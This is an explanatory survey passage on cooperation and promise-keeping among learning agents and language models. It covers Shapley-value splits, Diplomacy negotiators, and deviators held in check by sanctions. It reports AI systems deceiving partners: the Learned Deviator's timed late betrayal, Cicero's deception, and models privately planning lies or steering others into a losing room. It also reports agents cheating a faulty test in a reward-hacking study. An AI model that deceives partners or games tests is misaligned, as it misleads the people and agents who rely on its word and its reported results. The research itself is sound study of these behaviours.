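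Mak and colleagues trained their agents without telling them how much each team would save. The agents saw only the delivery locations and each other's offers, but they agreed on divisions that correlated well with the Shapley value.

### Agents that trained apart

Bachrach and colleagues trained the members of each group together, so the agents had 500,000 games to adjust to each other's demands. Agents built by different companies might make incompatible demands about how to split the reward when they meet.

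Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, tested learning agents in a repeated two-player game. If both players choose the first option, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Agents that had trained together earned average rewards of 2.69 and 1.34. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs of the same learning method, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70.

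With another method, the researchers could choose what the agents would treat as cooperation. Pairs that aimed for the highest total got rewards of about 4 and 1, and pairs that also aimed for equality got 2 each. When an agent of one type met an agent of the other, both got 0, because each treated the other's behavior as cheating and punished it. An agent could avoid this by accepting either arrangement, but then its partner could always get the one it preferred by refusing the other.

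### Language models choosing partners

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found that language models often failed to propose good deals, even though they could discuss a deal before committing to it. Copies of one model represented three groups, and one copy chose the plan that all three would vote on. In one game, a failed vote would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second representative vetoed, so the groups got only the points for a failed vote.

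In 60 games played under a unanimity rule, only 6 ended in a deal that benefited everyone. Showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised this to 31, which is no better than picking plans at random, since two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone. The representatives voted without error, approving every offer that helped all three groups and vetoing every offer that would have cost their own group points.

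Ali also compared voting rules, using an older model, GPT-4.1. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all of them left one group worse off. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. A veto protected the third party, as it would in Gifting, but it also led to many missed agreements.

*Shapley-Coop* (2025) is meant to help language models divide gains by estimating what each contributed. In its simplest example, one agent loses 1 unit of reward by pulling a lever, which lets another open a door and earn 10. Neither can earn anything alone, so the Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 evenly. The agent at the door should therefore give its partner 5.5, leaving each with 4.5. The method takes the team as given and doesn't address whether a member would do better outside it.

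Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let agents choose their groups. They counted an outcome as stable if no single agent said it would prefer to move. With ordinary prompts, 41.8 per cent of outcomes were stable, and a prompt that led the agents through a comparison of the possible groups raised this to 73.2 per cent. The models were from the GPT-4 generation, and the groups always split their gains equally. The researchers also did not test whether several agents would prefer to leave together, and such joint departures are what make the core of a voting game empty.

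Models may also choose partners for reasons unrelated to the payoff. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), language-model agents chose among partners who had different personalities, with ability controlled, and almost never picked the extraverted, agreeable or balanced ones. In human teams, agreeableness is among the personality traits that best predict performance.

Past treatment is a more sensible reason for choosing a partner, and it strongly affects many current models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into groups with arbitrary names and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points among a member of its own group, a member of another group and itself. In 11 of 15 OpenAI models, the shared history increased favouritism towards the agent's own group by roughly 3.5 to 8 points. The agents were mostly copying what they had seen.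 When Chen wrote histories in which everyone shared equally, the favouritism nearly vanished, and when an agent's own group had favoured outsiders, the agent did too. GPT-6 Astra almost always split the points evenly in live play, but it also favoured one group after reading a history in which others had done so.

Chen then offered agents a free move to another group when some groups were much richer than others. No agent accepted on eight of the 15 models, and at most 10 per cent did on six more. A direct invitation from a richer group persuaded 93 per cent of GPT-4o agents, but at most 3 per cent on six other OpenAI models and 2 per cent on the three Claude models tested. The agents were more loyal than the theory of the core would suggest, but moving did not change their wealth, and nobody offered them a larger share of a prize to abandon their partners, as party B did in the parliament.

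## What happens when agents can break their agreements

In the experiments on Gifting and team formation, the environment enforced agreements or fined the agents that broke them. The rules of the board game Diplomacy do neither. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and whoever gains a majority of its 34 supply centres wins. Before each turn, the players talk in private and can promise each other anything. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once.

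Players need each other's help because all units are equally strong. If France and Germany each order one unit into Burgundy, the two units block each other. France can win the contest two to one if its unit in Marseilles supports the move. But if Italy attacks Marseilles on the same turn, the support fails and Germany keeps France out. Germany therefore depends on an Italian order that it cannot see until its own is final.

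In 2020, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues trained agents to play a version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other (*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*). The agents first learned to imitate human players. They then improved by sampling plausible moves, simulating what the other players might do on the same turn, and learning from the moves with the best average result. They could not check every move because a turn offers between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders. The training produced one neural network that suggests moves and another that estimates each player's chance of winning.

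Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, again including Graepel, added negotiation to these agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022). They froze both networks, which kept the agents' basic skill at the game constant, so any difference in results came from how the agents made deals and whether they kept them.

### Peace pacts and joint moves

Every contract in the study is between two players and covers only the next turn. The researchers tried two protocols for agreeing on one.

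Under Mutual Proposal, the only contract is a peace pact. Neither side may move into a province the other occupies or a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The pact takes effect if both sides propose it, and an agent can have pacts with several players at once. An agent simulates the next turn with and without a pact, and proposes the pact if it raises the agent's own estimated chance of winning.

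Under Propose-Choose, a contract specifies the exact orders for every unit on both sides. Each agent can offer one contract to each other player. It then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal if they choose the same one. If an agent asks for too much, its partner will probably choose somebody else's offer.

To find offers that a partner might accept, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory for choosing among possible deals between two parties. Suppose a deal gives them chances of winning d₁ and d₂, and without it they would have d₁⁰ and d₂⁰. Among the deals that benefit both, the rule picks the one that maximises the product of their gains:

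(d₁ − d₁⁰) × (d₂ − d₂⁰)

For example, a deal that raises one player's chance by 6 percentage points and the other's by 1 scores 6, while a deal that raises both by 3 scores 9. The rule picks the second deal, although its total gain is smaller. It never picks a deal if another would be better for both players, and it treats the players alike if their options are alike. Changing the units for one player's gains doesn't affect which deal is picked, because it multiplies every score by the same number.

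The Nash bargaining solution considers only two parties and what each would have without a deal, whereas the Shapley value takes account of every possible coalition. Other players still matter, because an agent that fails to agree with one partner may find another. The agents therefore simulate the whole round of bargaining several times and raise a player's fallback value if that player has a good alternative. They estimate all these values from a sample of possible moves.

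The researchers first made the contracts binding and put between one and six negotiators in games with silent agents. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 56 per cent more often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more possible partners.

The ratio of 2.49 makes the benefit to negotiators look larger than it was. If six negotiators play one silent agent and every game has a single winner, then at that ratio each negotiator wins about 15.6 per cent of games and the silent agent 6.3 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent each for seven equal players. As in Gifting, the excluded player loses much more than any one ally gains.

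### Deviators

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts. They compared Baseline Negotiators, which always keep their contracts, with two kinds of deviator, which negotiate in the same way and differ only in how they move.

A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then chooses its move as if it hadn't. It doesn't even take its partner's promise into account, but it still won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators, because the contract restricted only the Negotiators.

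A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will honor their contract, then compares its best move overall with its best move under the contract. It breaks the contract if doing so would raise its estimated chance of winning by any amount. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators.

### Refusing to deal and sanctioning

The researchers tested two kinds of defender. Both start out like Baseline Negotiators and keep their own contracts, so they lose nothing when everyone is honest. They change their behaviour only towards an agent that has broken a contract with them, and do so for the rest of the game.

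Binary Negotiators stop making deals with the deviator. Sanctioning Agents also try to make it lose. Instead of maximising its own chance of winning, Vᵢ, a Sanctioning Agent maximises

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vⱼ is the deviator's chance and α sets how much weight the punishment gets. The researchers used α = 1. Suppose one move would leave the agent with a 20 per cent chance and the deviator with 30, while another would leave them with 18 and 22. The Sanctioning Agent picks the second, giving up 2 points to cost the deviator 8.

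Refusing to deal with Conditional Deviators always helped, but deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators. Their advantage was much smaller than against Baseline Negotiators. Sanctioning worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, which takes at least four of them in a seven-player game, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. The number of Sanctioning Agents matters because as many as six can work against a single deviator, but one on its own may have six deviators to punish.

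### The Learned Deviator

Conditional Deviators provoke retaliation early because they break contracts for the slightest gain. The Learned Deviator keeps every contract until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one is above a set threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. Only the two thresholds are learned. The researchers tried a grid of values against six Sanctioning Agents to find the pair that won most often.

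The researchers measure the ability to retaliate against a deviator as the smaller of two numbers, the winning chance of the deviator's strongest contract partner and the combined winning chance of the remaining players. If the deviator has a 60 per cent chance, the partner 35 and the remaining players 5, the measure is 5. Betrayal then counts as safe even though the partner is strong, because the game is almost a contest between two players and the partner already has every reason to attack.

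The best Learned Deviators honoured 99.8 per cent of their contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7 per cent under Propose-Choose. When they broke one, it was on average at turn 82 and turn 93 respectively, in games that averaged 101 and 110 turns. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that the design of Diplomacy rewards this strategy whoever is playing.

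The Learned Deviators won only 1.7 per cent more often than the Sanctioning Agents under Mutual Proposal and 1.0 per cent more often under Propose-Choose. In a game with seven players, a 1.7 per cent advantage means winning about 14.5 per cent of games instead of 14.3. Even this difference may be due to chance, because the researchers played just over 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds, which by a rough calculation gives a margin of error of almost 3 per cent in either direction. Picking the best pair of thresholds from a grid also tends to exaggerate the advantage.

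The Learned Deviator won about 53 per cent of the few games in which it broke a contract. But it had waited for a turn when the gain was large and retaliation looked weak, so it might have won many of those games anyway.

### Why sanctioning may not last

Kramár and colleagues describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only nearly stable. An agent might do slightly better by breaking a contract at the right moment. It might also do better by no longer punishing others, because punishing them lowers its own chance of winning. The more agents break their contracts, the more punishing them lowers that chance, and the stronger the reason to stop.

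Part of the problem is that everyone benefits when a deviator becomes weaker, including players that did nothing to weaken it. Tewolde and colleagues call players that leave the punishing to others "second-order free riders". When nobody breaks contracts, these players are also hard to spot because, with nothing to punish, they behave like everyone else.

In the main experiments, the researchers built punishment into the Sanctioning Agents, so the agents did not learn to punish and could not stop. The experiments therefore show that a fixed threat of punishment can make a self-interested agent keep almost all its contracts, but not that a group of learning agents would develop or maintain such a threat.

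### Whether this is honesty

Kramár and colleagues describe the communication in the Learned Deviator's games as almost entirely truthful. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary for DeepMind, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) wrote that sanctioning agents for broken promises "helps keep them honest".

The agent kept 99.8 per cent of its contracts, which is an excellent rate if honesty means doing what one said. But this rate counts all contracts equally, including the many that the agent had little to gain by breaking. The 0.2 per cent it broke were those it had most to gain by breaking. A partner that judged the agent by its record would trust it most near the end of the game, when betrayal was most likely.

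If dishonesty means promising one thing while planning another, the Learned Deviator is harder to classify. It negotiates just like an honest agent and decides whether to break the contract only when it moves, so it has no plan to betray when it signs. But its thresholds for breaking a contract are fixed before the game begins, so every promise has an exception its partner doesn't know about, and the agent is better described as reliable under threat than as honest.

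### Promises by language models

In 2022, Meta AI presented Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that negotiated with people in ordinary English. It played 40 games against 82 people, scored more than twice their average, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. Meta described honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) note in *Four Bridges* that later research found Cicero had acted deceptively despite being trained to be honest.

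General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises that four models made while playing France in eight games each. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2. The models broke 10 to 30 per cent of promises to stay out of another player's way, but 60 to 78 per cent of promises to support a unit or join an attack.

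Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a breach, and 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid. The models had particular trouble with support orders. Another language model identified the promises and judged whether the player had kept them, and its repeated judgements agreed 84 per cent of the time. The players were models from mid-2025, and nobody had tuned them against opponents that punish betrayal.

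Alliances may still have restrained OpenAI's o3, one of the stronger models. It stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew. It clearly outscored Kimi K2 when players could not talk, but its lead was small and not statistically significant when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated lies from changes of mind by having groups of five agents write a private plan, announce an action and then act, for ten rounds. How often a model broke its word depended on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so when everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9 per cent of the time when one player had to volunteer to accept a loss for the benefit of the group. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. In the games with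 the most broken promises, agents had already planned the deception privately in more than 90 per cent of cases. By this measure, those models were less honest than the Learned Deviator, which had no such plan.

Breaking promises did not always hurt the group. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke their promises more than 96 per cent of the time. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents said they would order expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned almost 3 points each.

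In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of one-off games, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make.

More recent models also mislead each other without being told to. In the game designed by Casey and colleagues, four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one where an agent loses a point. Only one agent knows which room to avoid. An agent alone with food gets 2 points and two who share get 1 each, so if one agent enters the bad room, the other three can each have a food room to themselves. The informed agent deceived the others in 73 per cent of games, with rates ranging from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable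 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

This measure of deception is broad because it includes staying silent, and the informed agent had promised nothing. But Claude Opus 5 proposed the bad room to another agent in 90 per cent of its games. Six of the eight models largely stopped deceiving when everyone knew that one player had the information, perhaps because the others could then hold somebody responsible. Distrust was also harmful, since agents that challenged an honest warning entered the bad room twice as often as those that did not.

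With only two players, there is less to negotiate about. In the 54 matches of *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game for language models, the players made many diplomatic offers but only once accepted peace, which meant a draw.

### Repeated play, reputation and courts

Kramár and colleagues suggest three ways to make cooperation more stable. Agents could play many games against the same opponents, so that a betrayal at the end of one game would have consequences in the next. They could track each other's reputations. Or something like a court could provide remedies for broken contracts, much like the fines in Gifting.

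Repeated play has had mixed effects on whether language models keep their promises. In the restaurant game of Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90 per cent throughout. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises rose from 10 per cent to more than 30 as it learned to leave the volunteering to others.

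Reputation has worked less well. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition and a sufficiently detailed reputation system can each support full cooperation among rational players. But their models averaged only 0.32 on the 0-to-1 cooperation scale when they changed partners every round and were shown each new partner's record, compared with 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered the average to 0.23, although this information should help to distinguish a justified punishment from a betrayal. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

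A public record of breaches might also encourage more of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

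The comparison with Diplomacy is limited. Vaid's agents cheated on a task rather than breaking a contract with anyone, and they faced no retaliation when a cheat was rejected. Kramár and colleagues' main experiments could not have shown cheating spread in this way, because their agents did not learn from watching each other. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test without a warning in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.
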